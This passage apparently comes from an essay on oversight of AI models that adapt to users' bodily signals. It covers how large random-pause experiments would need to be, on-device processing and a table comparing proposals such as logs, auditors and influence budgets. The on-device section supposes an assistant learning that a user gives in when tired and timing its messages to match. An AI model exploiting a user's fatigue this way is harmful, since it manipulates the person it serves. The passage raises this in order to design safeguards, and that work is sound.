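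Ruth would need almost a year to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on her own sleep. A group of 174 people could provide the same number of nights in two days, with each person sleeping one night with adaptation and one without. To detect lasting changes in preference, the company would have to withhold adaptation from some users for months and survey everyone before and after. By the earlier formula, it would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

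Researchers have already tested parts of this design with people. HeartSteps kept a random chance of sending nothing throughout its use, and Wei and colleagues switched sensing on and off within one session. *Constructive Alignment* describes a study that removed randomly chosen people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those people followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. None of these studies tested months of pauses in an assistant that reads bodily signals.

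An average could still miss harm to a small group. If the assistant changed 2% of its users by one standard deviation and left the rest unchanged, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting a change that small would take about 39,000 people in each group. Large companies have enough users, but they could use the same results to find out which messages influence people most. Outside researchers would therefore need access to the results, and the company would have to commit in advance to how it would respond to a harmful effect.

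### Keeping the data on the device

Ruth's phone could analyse her pulse without sending it to the company. BITE similarly stored the sites, times and page titles from a participant's browsing history in their browser. When a follow-up question appeared, it asked permission to share only the history from the relevant period. Most participants were comfortable with this, though three of the eight wanted finer control, for instance over individual pages.

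Local processing reduces the risk of leaks and unwanted sharing, but the assistant could still influence Ruth. Software on her phone could learn that she gives in when tired and time its messages accordingly, even if no readings left the device. Without pooled data from all users, a company could find it harder to discover weak effects, but so could an auditor. As a compromise, the phone could send only the results of the random pauses and her survey answers, with her permission.

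### What each proposal requires

All of these designs need some cooperation from the company, but they differ in what else they demand:

| Proposal | Main demand on the company | Model of preferences needed? | Effort from the user | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Show when it uses bodily data | No | Notice and interpret it | No |
| Mode without sensing | Remove data and instructions | No | Switch it on | Only as an experimental condition, with 24 people |
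| Log | Keep full records and admit auditors | No | Little, if an auditor reads it | No |
| Penalty | Accept less engagement | Yes | None | No, only in simulation |
| Path-specific objective | Give up reward gained by changing users | Yes | None | No, only in simulation |
| Influence budget | Accept a baseline and limits | Yes | None | No |
| Later ratings | Collect them and act on them | No | Answer twice | Yes, with eight people, but only the collection |
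| Preferences about preferences | Ask, and respect the answers | Yes, to predict changes | State wishes and give permission | No |
| Random pauses | Withhold adaptation and share results | No | Agree, and answer surveys | Related designs only |
| Processing on the device | Give up central access to readings | No | Little | Local storage only, with eight people |

The mode without sensing and the random pauses are the best places to start. Both use the same switch, and neither depends on a theory of what Ruth should want. The pauses would provide data for the more ambitious proposals, since setting a penalty or a budget requires an estimate of how much an assistant changes people. If the pauses showed that bodily data added almost nothing, the company could stop using the data to choose its messages. If they showed a large effect, Ruth would have a reason to use the switch.
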